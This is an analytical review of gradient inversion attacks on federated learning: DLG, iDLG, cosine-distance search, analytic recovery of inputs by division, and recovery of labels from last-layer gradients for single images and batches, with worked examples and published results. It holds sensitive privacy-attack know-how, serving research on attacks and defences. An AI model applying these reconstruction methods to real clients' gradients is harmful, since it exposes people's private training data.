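Geiping and colleagues blame ReLU for part of the trouble with L-BFGS. Their argument is that the optimiser has to approximate third derivatives, and in a ReLU network the higher derivatives are discontinuous. The Hessian of D shows where third derivatives come in:

H = 2 JᵀJ + 2 Σⱼ (g′ⱼ − gⱼ) ∇²g′ⱼ

Here J is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, ∂g′/∂x′, and j runs over the weights. The last factor, ∇²g′ⱼ, holds the second derivatives of a gradient entry with respect to the pixels, which are third derivatives of the loss because the entry is already a first derivative. In a smooth network, their contribution shrinks as the dummy gradient approaches the shared one, because they are multiplied by the mismatch between the two. This is one reason L-BFGS converges quickly once the gradients nearly match.

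The problem is worse than this argument implies, because in a ReLU network the gradient g′ itself jumps, and D jumps with it. Suppose a model passes its input through one ReLU unit, max(0, x − 1), and uses the result as its logit. If the client's input is 2 and its label is 1, the gradient of the unit's input weight is −0.538. For any guess below 1, the unit is off, the dummy gradient is zero and D is flat at 0.289. Just above 1, D drops to 0.0014. An attacker who starts at 0 is therefore close to an almost perfect match, but the slope at 0 is exactly zero, so PyTorch's L-BFGS stops before its first step.

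Real networks have thousands of units, and some are always on, so the slope rarely falls to zero. But a pair recorded while a unit switches on or off takes its two slopes from different pieces of the function. If that pair passes the check on y·s, it stays in memory for up to 100 more accepted pairs and distorts the steps computed from it. *R-GAP* (2020), whose attack works back through the network layer by layer, adds LeakyReLU to the list of difficult activations. LeakyReLU has a small slope for negative inputs, which removes the flat region in the example but leaves the kink.

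ReLU cannot be the whole explanation, though. Geiping and colleagues' version of the DLG search also did badly on a smooth sigmoid network once that network was trained. They observed that gradients are much smaller in trained networks, and PyTorch's thresholds don't adjust for this. If every gradient entry becomes 100 times smaller, D and its slope become 10,000 times smaller, so the optimiser may discard useful pairs and stop early. Multiplying D by a large constant would fix this, but it would not restore any information that the small gradient had lost.

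### Changing the distance and the optimiser

Geiping and colleagues changed both parts of the search. In place of the squared distance, they minimised

1 − (g′·g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖)

This is the cosine distance, which is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. They argued that the length mainly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while the direction carries most of the information about the image. The attack therefore searches for an image that would change the model's predictions in a similar way to the original.

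The one-pixel model shows the advantage of the cosine distance if the attacker has both the weight gradient and the bias gradient. Their ratio is the input, so the direction of the vector they form identifies the input, while its length only indicates how far the model is from certainty. At a guess of 10, where the model is almost certain, the slope of the squared distance is about 0.0002 and the slope of the cosine distance is about 0.008, roughly 40 times steeper. With the weight gradient alone, the cosine distance would be useless, because the gradient would be a single number with the same sign for every positive input.

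They also replaced L-BFGS with Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of the slope and its square for each pixel and doesn't estimate curvature from pairs. They gave Adam only the sign of each slope. A pixel whose slope keeps the same sign moves by the full step size at every iteration, while one whose sign keeps flipping moves less. No pixel can move further than the step size in one iteration, here 0.1 at first, so one bad estimate can't move the image far. With the original squared distance and a start at 6, this optimiser would need about 35 steps to get near 2.51. It would avoid both the slow progress and the large jump, but would still reach the false match.

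The attack also keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 and adds a total variation penalty, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckled images.

### The comparison on 100 images

The table sets this attack's mean PSNR beside the earlier results for the DLG type of search on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images.

| Network | Weights | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, signed Adam |
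|---|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network | untrained | 46.25 dB | 18.00 dB |
| Small sigmoid network | trained | 13.24 dB | 18.08 dB |
| ResNet | untrained | 10.29 dB | 19.83 dB |
| ResNet | trained | 6.90 dB | 13.95 dB |

The old combination scores 28 dB higher on the network that suits it, and the new combination scores 5 to 10 dB higher on the other three. The total variation penalty is a more likely cause of the 28 dB gap than Adam's step size, because the penalty can favour an image smoother than the client's over an exact copy. The step size falls tenfold three times during a run and ends at 0.0001, which is small enough for a close match.

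The number of attempts favoured L-BFGS, which had 16 restarts per image on the small network and 8 on the ResNet, each with 300 iterations. If each iteration is a call to the optimiser, as in DLG's own code, this allows up to 96,000 updates per image on the small network and 48,000 on the ResNet. Adam had a single run of 4,800 iterations and took significantly less time. On the other hand, Geiping and colleagues varied the strength of the total variation penalty between networks, and used no penalty on the untrained ResNet. A real attacker would have to choose the strength without seeing the client's image.

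The appendix gives L-BFGS a learning rate of 0.0001. At that rate, each update would cover one ten-thousandth of the proposed step, and even on a perfect parabola 6,000 updates would cover only 45% of the distance to the minimum. This is hard to reconcile with the 46.25 dB on the first network, where the search must have come very close to most images. Either the actual rate was higher or the reported iterations are not single updates. The weak results in the other rows are therefore less certain evidence against L-BFGS at the settings Zhu and colleagues used.

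Because the comparison changes both the distance and the optimiser, it doesn't show which change mattered. To separate the effects, Geiping and colleagues altered one part of their attack at a time on a trained ResNet-18. They report mean scores over ten CIFAR-10 images, with standard errors.

| Version of the attack | Mean PSNR |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 20.12 ± 1.02 dB |
| No total variation penalty | 19.96 ± 0.75 dB |
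| Squared distance instead of cosine | 15.13 ± 0.70 dB |
| L-BFGS instead of Adam | 5.13 ± 0.50 dB |

Going back to the squared distance lowers the score by 5 dB, which means about three times the squared error. Going back to L-BFGS lowers it by 15 dB, or more than 30 times the squared error, and leaves it far below the score of a plain image of the average colour. The penalty made no measurable difference. The test used only ten images, but a gap of 15 dB is much too large to be chance. The optimiser was therefore the bigger obstacle on this network, and L-BFGS failed even with the cosine distance. The test doesn't cover smooth networks, where L-BFGS had worked best.

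### Is cosine distance really better?

Yin and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about the distance. On ImageNet, with Adam as the optimiser, they found that Euclidean distance beat cosine. Their evidence is a comparison of the final dummy gradient with the client's:

| Distance minimised | Euclidean distance at the end | Cosine distance at the end | Entries with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
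| Cosine | 5.965 | 0.139 | 79.0% |
| Euclidean | 3.835 | 0.110 | 80.9% |

Minimising the Euclidean distance produced the lower Euclidean distance, as expected. The second column is more informative, because it shows that minimising the Euclidean distance also produced a lower cosine distance than minimising the cosine distance did. This is a convincing optimisation result for that network, but it doesn't establish that the images were better, since a closer gradient can belong to a worse image and the table doesn't include image quality.

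Yin and colleagues also use a different Euclidean distance from DLG's. DLG sums the squares of all the differences, so a layer whose mismatch is ten times larger counts a hundred times as much. Yin and colleagues add up one unsquared distance per layer, so the same layer counts only ten times as much. This avoids some of the sensitivity to magnitude that Geiping and colleagues objected to. The networks also differed, since Yin and colleagues trained theirs mostly without labels and fitted only the last layer to the classification task. The two results are compatible if squaring was a large part of the problem with the 2019 distance, though neither group tested that directly.

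Yin and colleagues compared whole attacks on batches of eight ImageNet images. The attack by Geiping and colleagues scored 11.70 dB, while DLG scored 10.25 dB, barely above the 9.96 dB of the noise that the searches started from. But DLG also had to find the labels, which the other attack was given, so the difference in scores may not be due to the distance measure.

More recent tests haven't produced a clear winner either. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind DLG, compared iDLG, which uses Euclidean distance, with Geiping and colleagues' cosine attack. They ran both attacks in the same software on an untrained ResNet-18, with a total variation penalty, up to 30,000 iterations and five tries per image.

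| Dataset | iDLG: PSNR | iDLG: LPIPS | Cosine attack: PSNR | Cosine attack: LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25.50 dB | 0.069 | 22.65 dB | 0.056 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.86 dB | 0.016 | 22.13 dB | 0.064 |
| Faces (CelebA-HQ) | 13.33 dB | 0.957 | 12.63 dB | 0.902 |
| ImageNet | 13.49 dB | 0.838 | 14.41 dB | 0.771 |
| Tissue images (LC25000) | 12.09 dB | 0.826 | 14.21 dB | 0.646 |

Euclidean distance gives better PSNR on three of the five datasets, while cosine gives better LPIPS on four. Each figure is an average over only 20 trials, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

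*Cracking Federated Privacy* attributes part of the variation to the network's starting weights, which affect how many entries of the shared gradient are exactly zero. Across three ways of drawing random weights, the share of zeros on CIFAR-10 rose from 24% to 28%, and the cosine attack's mean PSNR fell from 37.90 to 22.65 dB. The correlation between zeros and PSNR was −0.48 for the cosine attack and −0.56 for iDLG. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that matching the gradient's direction is more robust. The drop in PSNR is large, but with 20 images per dataset, the difference between the correlations is weak support for that conclusion.

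Their remedy uses both kinds of information in two stages. The first matches the direction of the gradient to recover the overall image. The second preserves that match and also matches the size of each entry, with less weight on the largest entries. On the same untrained ResNet-18, this reached 47.74 dB on CIFAR-10, against 25.50 dB for the best of the older attacks. The two stages had up to 30,000 iterations each, twice the limit for the other attacks, but extra time alone seems unlikely to account for the 22 dB gap. An untrained ReLU network can therefore leak a 32×32 image about as precisely as the small sigmoid network did in 2020, which means L-BFGS failed on the ResNet largely because the search was inadequate.

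Comparing gradients by direction rather than size remains common. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) describes the purpose of cosine distance as ignoring magnitude, and Valadi and colleagues base their attacks on cosine distance with signed gradient steps. They also found that rounding error can make the search fail, independently of curvature. On YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector, their objective varied by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between the starting noise and the client's image. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so rounding errors hid the slope, and the attack failed until they switched to double precision.

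## Reading the label of a single image from the last layer's gradient

DLG searches for the image and its label together, and sometimes finds the wrong label. Zhao and colleagues showed that, for a single image, an attacker can instead read the label from the signs of the entries in the last layer's gradient.

### The sign rule

Let t be the true class. The cross-entropy loss is then

ℓ = −log pₜ = −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

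Differentiating the last term with respect to logit zᵢ gives exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pᵢ. The term −zₜ contributes −1 if i is the true class and nothing otherwise. Together,

∂ℓ/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

The derivative of the loss with respect to a class's score is pₜ − 1 for the true class and pᵢ for every other class. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the derivative is negative for the true class and positive for all the rest.

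The client sends derivatives with respect to weights, not logits. But most classifiers end in a fully connected layer, which computes each logit as zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Here h is the layer's input, wᵢ is the row of weights for class i, and bᵢ is that class's bias. By the chain rule,

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = pᵢ − yᵢ

If the layer has biases, their gradient is the list of logit derivatives, and the attacker can find the label by looking for the negative entry, as *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (2024) points out. Zhao and colleagues' rule needs only the weight gradient. Each of its rows is a multiple of the same vector h, and only the true class has a negative multiple, so its row points the opposite way from all the others.

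The weight gradient has the same structure in every fully connected layer. In *GDBR*, Zhang and Chow (2024) write it for one example as the outer product δhᵀ, where δ is the column of derivatives with respect to the layer's outputs and h is the layer's input. Each entry is one element of δ times one element of h. A last layer with 768 inputs and 100 classes has 76,800 weights, but for a single image their gradients are all products of 100 + 768 = 868 numbers. Comparing the number of gradient entries with the number of pixels, as in the argument that gradients are larger than images, therefore overstates how much the attacker learns.

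There are two ways to find the odd row. If h has no negative entries, as after a ReLU or sigmoid activation, the true class's row is the one with negative numbers in it. Otherwise the attacker can take the inner product of each pair of rows:

∂ℓ/∂wᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂wⱼ = (pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) ‖h‖²

The dot product of two classes' gradient rows is negative if one of the classes is the true one and positive if neither is. iDLG therefore picks the class whose row has a product of zero or less with every other row. The proof uses only the loss and the last layer, so the rest of the network can have any architecture and be at any stage of training.

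### A layer with three classes

Suppose the last layer takes the input (1, 2) and outputs logits for three classes, and the true class is 2. If all the weights and biases are zero, all three logits are zero, so each class gets a probability of 1/3.

| Class | Bias gradient | Row of the weight gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) |
| 2 | −2/3 | (−2/3, −4/3) |
| 3 | 1/3 | (1/3, 2/3) |

Row 2 is the only one with negative entries. The inner products also single it out, because its product with each of rows 1 and 3 is −10/9, while the product of rows 1 and 3 is 5/9.

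The attacker can also recover the input by dividing any row by its bias gradient. For class 2, (−2/3, −4/3) divided by −2/3 is (1, 2), and the other two rows give the same answer.

An attacker who has the input can also calculate the label a second way. They know the layer's weights, so they can compute the probabilities, which are 1/3 each here. Subtracting the bias gradient from them gives the label: (1/3 − 1/3, 1/3 + 2/3, 1/3 − 1/3) = (0, 1, 0). This calculation doesn't assume that the label is one-hot.

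### Working back through fully connected layers

Phong and colleagues had already used this division in 2017. Geiping and colleagues extended it to fully connected networks of any depth, trained with any loss. Their Proposition 3.1 covers a network with a biased fully connected layer preceded only by other fully connected layers, which don't need biases. The gradient then determines the network's input uniquely if, in each of these layers, the loss has a non-zero derivative with respect to at least one output.

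The attacker starts at the biased layer and works backwards:

1. Choose a row whose bias gradient is not zero and divide its weight gradient by that number. The result is the layer's input.
2. Multiply the layer's bias gradients by the transposed weight matrix. This gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the same input, which is also the previous layer's output.
3. Carry the derivative back through the activation. For ReLU, keep the entries where the output from step 1 is positive and set the others to zero.
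4. In the previous layer, divide a row of the weight gradient by the matching derivative from step 3. This gives that layer's input without using a bias. Repeat from step 2, with these derivatives in place of the bias gradients, until the input is the image.

If the first layer has biases, a single division recovers the image and the attacker can ignore the rest of the network.

To meet the condition on the derivatives in a ReLU layer, the attacker needs at least one unit that is on. Step 2 would fail if the three-class layer sat on top of other layers, because its zero weights would make those layers' gradients zero. Random starting weights avoid this problem.

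Division is also the basis for attacks on whole batches when the network's first layer is fully connected, as in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (2026).

### Why division fails in a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer applies the same filter weights at every position, so the gradient of one weight is a sum over positions. Consider an image of three pixels, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a filter with two weights that fits in two positions. Its outputs are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and w₁x₂ + w₂x₃ + b. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs, then

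∂ℓ/∂w₁ = δ₁x₁ + δ₂x₂

∂ℓ/∂w₂ = δ₁x₂ + δ₂x₃

∂ℓ/∂b = δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose the pixels are 1, 2 and 4, and the derivatives δ₁ and δ₂ are both 1. The weight gradients are then 3 and 6, and the bias gradient is 2. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives 1.5 and 3, which are averages of neighbouring pixels. Even an attacker who knows δ₁ and δ₂ has only two equations for the three unknown pixels. The values 2, 1 and 5 also satisfy both equations.

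A second filter can resolve the ambiguity. If its derivatives are 1 and −1, it adds the equations x₁ − x₂ = −1 and x₂ − x₃ = −2, and only the client's pixels satisfy all four. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues, 2025) uses such equations in an attack called R-CONV. The attack obtains the derivatives by working backwards from the fully connected layers, as in the steps above. It works with ReLU because it needs only the activation's slope, not its inverse.

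The number of filters must be at least the number of pixels in one colour channel divided by the number of weights each filter has for that channel. This means at least 41 filters for a 32×32 image with 5×5 filters, and 1,024 for a 224×224 photograph with 7×7 filters. Eltaras and colleagues call the method impractical for the early layers of networks that take large images.

If the activation is invertible, the attacker can also work out the layer's outputs, each of which adds an equation. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) counts how many independent equations the gradients and outputs provide together. It compares small networks with a single convolutional layer of six filters. With 3×3 filters and a stride of 1, there were enough equations for all 3,072 pixel values, and R-GAP recovered two CIFAR-10 images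 with no measurable error. With 4×4 filters and a stride of 2, the system was 1,470 equations short, and the mean squared error rose to 0.035. An attacker can't recover the input to a convolutional layer by simple division, but may still be able to recover it by other means, depending on the layer's dimensions.

Even where the equations yield nothing more, the attacker still has h, the input to the last layer, which can help the search for the image. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, attacked a small convolutional network and replaced the term that matched the last layer's gradient with one that matched h directly. The mean PSNR rose by about 3 to 5 dB. The attacker gains no information, since h comes from the same gradient, but the information is evidently easier to use in the search when h is matched directly.

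### The iDLG algorithm and its results

iDLG first compares the rows of the last layer's weight gradient and takes the class whose row opposes all the others. It then runs DLG's search with the label fixed at that class, so each step moves only the pixels of the dummy image. Zhao and colleagues also used L-BFGS with a learning rate of 1.

Zhao and colleagues followed Zhu and colleagues' test settings, using LeNet, a small convolutional network, with random weights. They ran each method for 300 iterations on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and LFW, shrinking the LFW faces to 32×32 pixels. They repeated every experiment 1,000 times, drawing new weights each time.

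| Dataset | Classes | Correct labels, DLG | Correct labels, iDLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 89.9% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 83.3% | 100% |
| LFW | 5,749 | 79.1% | 100% |

The last column matches the proof's prediction. DLG's success rate of 79.1% means that the joint search usually worked, since a random guess among 5,749 people would be right about 0.02% of the time. When DLG returned the wrong label, the whole search may have failed, and the wrong label may have been a result of that failure as much as a cause. Supplying the right label would not fix every such run.

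On all three datasets, iDLG recovered a larger share of images than DLG to a given accuracy, and the gap was widest on LFW. Zhao and colleagues also show one face for which iDLG needed 90 iterations to reach a quality that took DLG 200. They don't give an average number of iterations, so this one example is weak evidence that iDLG is generally faster.

### What a known label does for the search

Knowing the label reduces the number of unknowns in the search. For a CIFAR-100 image, DLG adjusts 100 label entries alongside 3,072 pixel values, so fixing the label removes only 3% of the unknowns. For an LFW face, which has 5,749 label entries, it removes 65%. This may partly explain why iDLG's advantage was greatest on LFW.

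A known label also gives the distance a simpler shape. In the three-class layer, suppose the attacker searches for the input (1, 2) by matching the weight gradient. With the correct label, the distance from a guess h′ is

D = ⅔ ‖h′ − h‖²

With the correct label, D is a round bowl with its lowest point at the client's input. If the attacker instead fixes the label at class 1, the lowest point moves to (−0.5, −1), where D is still 2.5. The search then moves towards a scaled-down copy of the input with its signs reversed.

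A joint search has to determine the brightness of the input and the certainty of the label at the same time, and the weight gradient alone can't separate them. The input (2, 4) with the soft label (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) produces exactly the same weight gradient as the client's input and label, because doubling the input offsets halving the error. The bias gradient does distinguish the two pairs. Once the label is fixed at class 2, only the input (1, 2) matches the weight gradient.

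In a deep network, D is not convex even when the label is correct, so iDLG has the same difficulties as DLG with ReLU and trained weights. Still, *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) credits label extraction with faster recovery and less computation, and many later attacks assume the label is known. Geiping and colleagues and Chen and Campbell explicitly base this assumption on Zhao and colleagues' result.

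### Smoothed and mixed labels

The sign rule assumes a one-hot label, but two common training techniques use soft ones. Label smoothing takes a little weight from the true class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportion.

Smoothing the three-class label by 10% turns (0, 1, 0) into (0.033, 0.933, 0.033). Whether the rule survives then depends on the network's probabilities.

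| Probabilities | p − y | Class the inner-product test picks |
|---|---|---|
| (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | (0.300, −0.600, 0.300) | 2, correct |
| (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | (−0.023, 0.047, −0.023) | 2, correct |
| (0.01, 0.94, 0.05) | (−0.023, 0.007, 0.017) | 1, wrong |

With equal probabilities, as in many untrained networks, smoothing only shrinks the gradient by 10% and the signs stay the same. In the table's second row, the network gives the true class a higher probability than the smoothed label does, so every sign flips. Searching for the negative gradient row now turns up two, both wrong, but the inner-product test still works because class 2's gradient row is the only one with its sign. In the table's third row, both tests fail. With more classes, several gradient rows may have each sign, and then no row has the opposite sign to all the others.

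This gives a client little protection if the last layer has biases. The attacker can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to get the layer's input h, compute the probabilities from h, and subtract the bias gradient from them to get the exact label, soft or hard.

Without biases, the attacker knows the direction of h but not its length. Wang, Liang and He reduce the problem to finding that length. They prove that the entries of the candidate label sum to one for any length, so checking the sum doesn't help the attacker find the right one. Requiring non-negative entries still leaves a range of possible answers, as the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 4) illustrate. The attacker must therefore assume something about the label's form. For label smoothing, they look for a length that makes all entries except the largest equal, and for mixup, all except the two largest.

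In tests with ResNet-50 on three image datasets, this method recovered more than 95% of both smoothed and mixed labels. It also made it possible to reconstruct images from the gradients of a four-layer fully connected network without biases. Over 100 images, the mean PSNR was 51.30 dB with smoothed labels and 66.80 dB with mixed ones, so typical pixel errors were less than 0.3%.

The assumption does not always determine the label. If all the probabilities are equal, a smoothed label gives the same weight gradient as a one-hot label with a shorter h. Both labels have the required form, so we cannot distinguish them using only the last layer's weight gradient.

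Wang, Liang and He also measured how much the label affects the reconstructed image. They attacked LeNet on CIFAR-10 images with soft labels, using either the true soft label, the one-hot label that iDLG would supply, or a label optimized jointly with the image, as in DLG. The table shows the mean PSNR in decibels.

| Labels | Distance | Weights | True label | Joint search | One-hot label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
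| Mixed | Euclidean | untrained | 28.27 | 24.26 | 10.70 |
| Mixed | Euclidean | trained | 19.28 | 16.93 | 9.34 |
| Mixed | cosine | untrained | 25.76 | 26.45 | 23.01 |
| Mixed | cosine | trained | 24.56 | 22.71 | 15.51 |
| Smoothed | Euclidean | untrained | 21.33 | 18.98 | 10.64 |
| Smoothed | Euclidean | trained | 11.70 | 11.86 | 8.72 |
| Smoothed | cosine | untrained | 23.13 | 24.09 | 22.89 |
| Smoothed | cosine | trained | 18.99 | 18.56 | 17.40 |

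Fixing a one-hot label gave the worst result in all eight settings. An attacker who doesn't know whether the client softens its labels would be safer with DLG's joint search than with iDLG. Knowing the true label raised the PSNR by 2 to 4 dB in three of the four Euclidean settings, but with cosine distance and untrained weights the joint search did slightly better.

Using a one-hot label lowered reconstruction quality least, by only 0.24 dB, with smoothed labels, cosine distance and untrained weights. With Euclidean distance, the same mistake lowered it by more than 10 dB. This would be expected if the untrained network gave the classes similar probabilities, because smoothing would then mainly change the gradient's length, which cosine distance ignores.

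### Other losses and negative activations

The sign rule also depends on the loss. If the client minimises the squared error Σᵢ (zᵢ − yᵢ)² instead, the derivative for logit i is 2(zᵢ − yᵢ), whose sign depends on the logit. With logits of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and true class 2, the derivatives are −1, −1.6 and 0.6, and the inner-product test wrongly returns class 3. The rule still holds for some other losses, such as binary cross-entropy with a separate sigmoid on each logit, where the derivative is again a probability minus a label entry and so is negative only for the true class.

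Closed-form recovery of h doesn't depend on the loss. An attacker who has h can compute the logits and look for the label that produces the observed bias gradient. With squared error, each label entry equals the logit minus half its bias gradient. For class 2, this gives 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.

Some activations, such as tanh and LeakyReLU, can be negative. *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) ties the simple sign test to non-negative activations for this reason. Changing the three-class layer's input to (1, −2) gives these rows:

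| Class | Row of the weight gradient |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, −2/3) |
| 2 | (−2/3, 4/3) |
| 3 | (1/3, −2/3) |

Every row now has a negative entry, and choosing the rows with negative sums would wrongly give classes 1 and 3. The inner products are still −10/9 between row 2 and each of the others and 5/9 between rows 1 and 3, so we can still use them to identify class 2 as the label.

The inner-product test needs at least three non-zero rows. A model with two logits has only two rows, which always point in opposite directions, so both pass the test and it can't identify the label. If the weights are zero, an input h from class 1 and an input −h from class 2 produce the same weight gradient. The bias gradient is enough to identify the label, as is knowing that h has no negative entries.

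### Very confident networks

The same failure can occur in a model with many classes. Wang, Liang and He tested iDLG on one-hot labels with ResNet-50 and found accuracies of 100%, 99.9% and 95.6% on three image datasets, contradicting the claim that it always succeeds. They trace the failures to randomly initialised networks that give one wrong class a probability of exactly 1. Only two rows of the gradient are then non-zero, and they are equal and opposite.

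In theory, softmax never returns exactly 0 or 1, so these cases come from rounding. In single precision, a probability rounds to zero once its logit is a little over 100 below the largest logit, which is an extreme gap for any network.

Wang, Liang and He say that no current algorithm can resolve these cases, but that seems too pessimistic. The inner-product test failed even though the gradient still contained the label. A standard ResNet-50 passes the output of a ReLU through an average before the last layer, so h has no negative entries, and the row of the weight gradient with negative entries belongs to the true class. The bias gradient would also identify that class.

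As a network becomes more certain of the correct class, every row of the gradient shrinks towards zero, which doesn't by itself change the signs. But when the total probability of the other classes falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, the true class's row rounds to exactly zero, while the other rows can still be non-zero. No row is then negative, but the inner-product test accepts a product of zero, so it can still pick the true class. If every row rounds to zero, the last layer's gradient contains no information about the label. In that case, Wang, Liang and He's code returns the model's own prediction, which a real attacker could not compute without the client's image.

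Small gradients are also easier to hide with noise. Wang, Liang and He added random noise to the last layer's gradient of an untrained ResNet-18 and tried to recover smoothed labels for 100 images. They recovered all 100 labels with a noise variance of up to 0.01. At a variance of 0.1, they recovered 45 with Gaussian noise and 36 with Laplace noise. A well-trained network has much smaller gradients, so less noise would probably be enough to hide the labels.

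Some systems encrypt only the last layer's gradient. Zhang and Chow argue that this isn't enough, because backpropagation carries the logit derivatives into the previous layer, where an attacker can estimate them.

Zhao and colleagues state that the sign rule also requires the attacker to have a separate gradient for every image. In a batch, each image has its own h and label, so the average of their gradients is generally not a multiple of a single vector.

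## Recovering labels when several images share one gradient

iDLG's inner-product test can already fail on a batch of two images.

### The three-class layer with a second image

In the three-class example, the first image gives the last layer the input (1, 2) and belongs to class 2. We now add a second image, which gives the input (3, 0) and belongs to class 1. All weights and biases are still zero, so every class has a probability of 1/3 on both images.

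| Class | Row from image 1 | Row from image 2 | Averaged row | Sum of averaged row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 2/3) | (−2, 0) | (−5/6, 1/3) | −1/2 |
| 2 | (−2/3, −4/3) | (1, 0) | (1/6, −2/3) | −1/2 |
| 3 | (1/3, 2/3) | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1 |

The client sends only the averaged rows. Their inner products are −13/36 for classes 1 and 2, −4/9 for classes 1 and 3, and −1/9 for classes 2 and 3. None of these is positive, so all three rows pass iDLG's test, including the row for class 3, which isn't in the batch.

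If the layer's inputs are never negative, a negative row sum still proves that the class is in the batch, because an image lowers the sum only for its own class and raises it for every other class. A class with a positive sum may also be in the batch, since the positive terms from other images can outweigh the negative ones.

This happens when we add a third image to the batch, with input (6, 0) and class 1. The image from class 2 contributes −2 to the sum for class 2, but the two images from class 1 add 1 and 2 to the same sum. The total is 1, or 1/3 after averaging, so class 2 looks absent.

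In an untrained network with K classes, each class gets a probability of about 1/K. If the images' inputs to the last layer are of similar size, a class with one image keeps its negative sum only while the batch is smaller than the number of classes, which allows at most nine images for MNIST and 999 for ImageNet. After training, the negative sign can disappear at much smaller batch sizes. An image that the network classifies with 99% confidence contributes only −0.01 times the size of its input, and a single other image that gives the class a probability of 2% can cancel it.

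### Ranking classes by their smallest entry

Yin and colleagues replaced the sum of each row with its smallest entry. In the batch of three, the averaged rows are:

| Class | Averaged row | Sum | Smallest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−17/9, 2/9) | −5/3 | −17/9 |
| 2 | (7/9, −4/9) | 1/3 | −4/9 |
| 3 | (10/9, 2/9) | 4/3 | 2/9 |

Both images from class 1 have a second input of zero, so they add nothing to the second column that could cancel the −4/9 in class 2's row. A row with a negative sum must have at least one negative entry, but so can a row with a positive sum. Checking each row's smallest entry therefore finds every class that checking the sum finds, and sometimes more. It misses a class only if the other images offset that class's negative contribution in every column, of which the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048.

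The attack sorts the classes by their smallest entries and returns the first B. Yin and colleagues tested it on 10,000 ImageNet images, using a trained ResNet-50 with 71% accuracy, and compared it with an extension of iDLG that uses row sums. These are the shares of labels recovered from the training set:

| Batch size | Row sums (iDLG, extended) | Smallest entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
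| 8 | 95.89% | 99.56% |
| 32 | 89.88% | 99.29% |
| 64 | 84.51% | 98.79% |
| 96 | 80.53% | 97.88% |

At a batch size of 96, recovering labels from row sums gives about 19 wrong labels per batch, while using the smallest entries gives about two. Results on the validation set were similar.

Both columns come from batches in which no label repeats. If all 1,000 ImageNet classes are equally common, the chance of at least one repeat is 3% for 8 images, 39% for 32, 68% for 48 and 99% for 96. Yin and colleagues say that random batches much smaller than the number of classes generally have no repeats, but this is true only of very small batches. Repeats would do limited damage on ImageNet, since a batch of 96 would contain only four or five on average. The damage would be much worse for a client with few classes. The batch of three above has two images from class 1, but the method must return three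 different classes, so it wrongly includes class 3.

### Counting the images in each class

To handle repeats, the attacker needs the number of images in each class, cᵢ. Averaging the derivative pᵢ − yᵢ over the batch gives the bias gradient:

∂ℓ/∂bᵢ = p̄ᵢ − cᵢ/B

Here p̄ᵢ is the average probability that the network gives class i across the batch. An attacker who knew p̄ᵢ could solve for the count. In the batch of three, the bias gradients are −1/3, 0 and 1/3, and p̄ᵢ is 1/3 for every class, so the counts are 2, 1 and 0. The attacker can run the network on their own images but not on the client's, so they have to estimate p̄ᵢ. The later methods differ mainly in how they do this.

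For a single gradient, the attacker only needs to know how many images have each label, not which image has which. The gradient is an average that doesn't depend on the order of the images, so the attacker can assign the labels to the dummy images in any order.

Wainakh, Ventola and colleagues (2022), in *User-Level Label Leakage from Gradients in Federated Learning*, developed a counting method called LLG that works from the row sums of the weight gradient:

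row sum for class i ≈ cᵢ × impact + offsetᵢ

The impact is the negative change caused by one more image of a class. The offset is the positive part that comes from the probabilities. The derivation assumes that all images in the batch have the same input to the last layer, so the formula is approximate.

An attacker with similar images can run them through the model to estimate both quantities. In the batch of three, the layer's two inputs add up to 3, 3 and 6 for the three images, or 4 on average. This makes the impact −4/3 and the offset 4/3. LLG then proceeds as follows:

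1. Add one label for each class with a negative row sum, and subtract the impact from that sum. Only class 1 qualifies, and its sum goes from −5/3 to −1/3.
2. Subtract the offset from every sum, which leaves −5/3, −1 and 0.
3. Add a label for the class with the lowest sum, subtract the impact from that sum, and repeat until there are B labels. This adds class 1 again and then class 2.

This correctly gives two images from class 1 and one from class 2. Without the model or any images, the attacker must set the offset to zero and estimate the impact from the negative row sums alone. The same steps then return class 1 three times.

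Wainakh and colleagues tested the method on untrained networks with up to 128 images in a batch. Half of each batch came from one class and a quarter from another, to imitate the uneven data of real clients. With auxiliary images, the LLG+ variant recovered more than 98% of the labels on all four datasets. Without auxiliary images, accuracy ranged from about 75% on a task with five hair colours to 100% on CIFAR-100. This difference was expected, because the offset is smaller when more classes share the probability.

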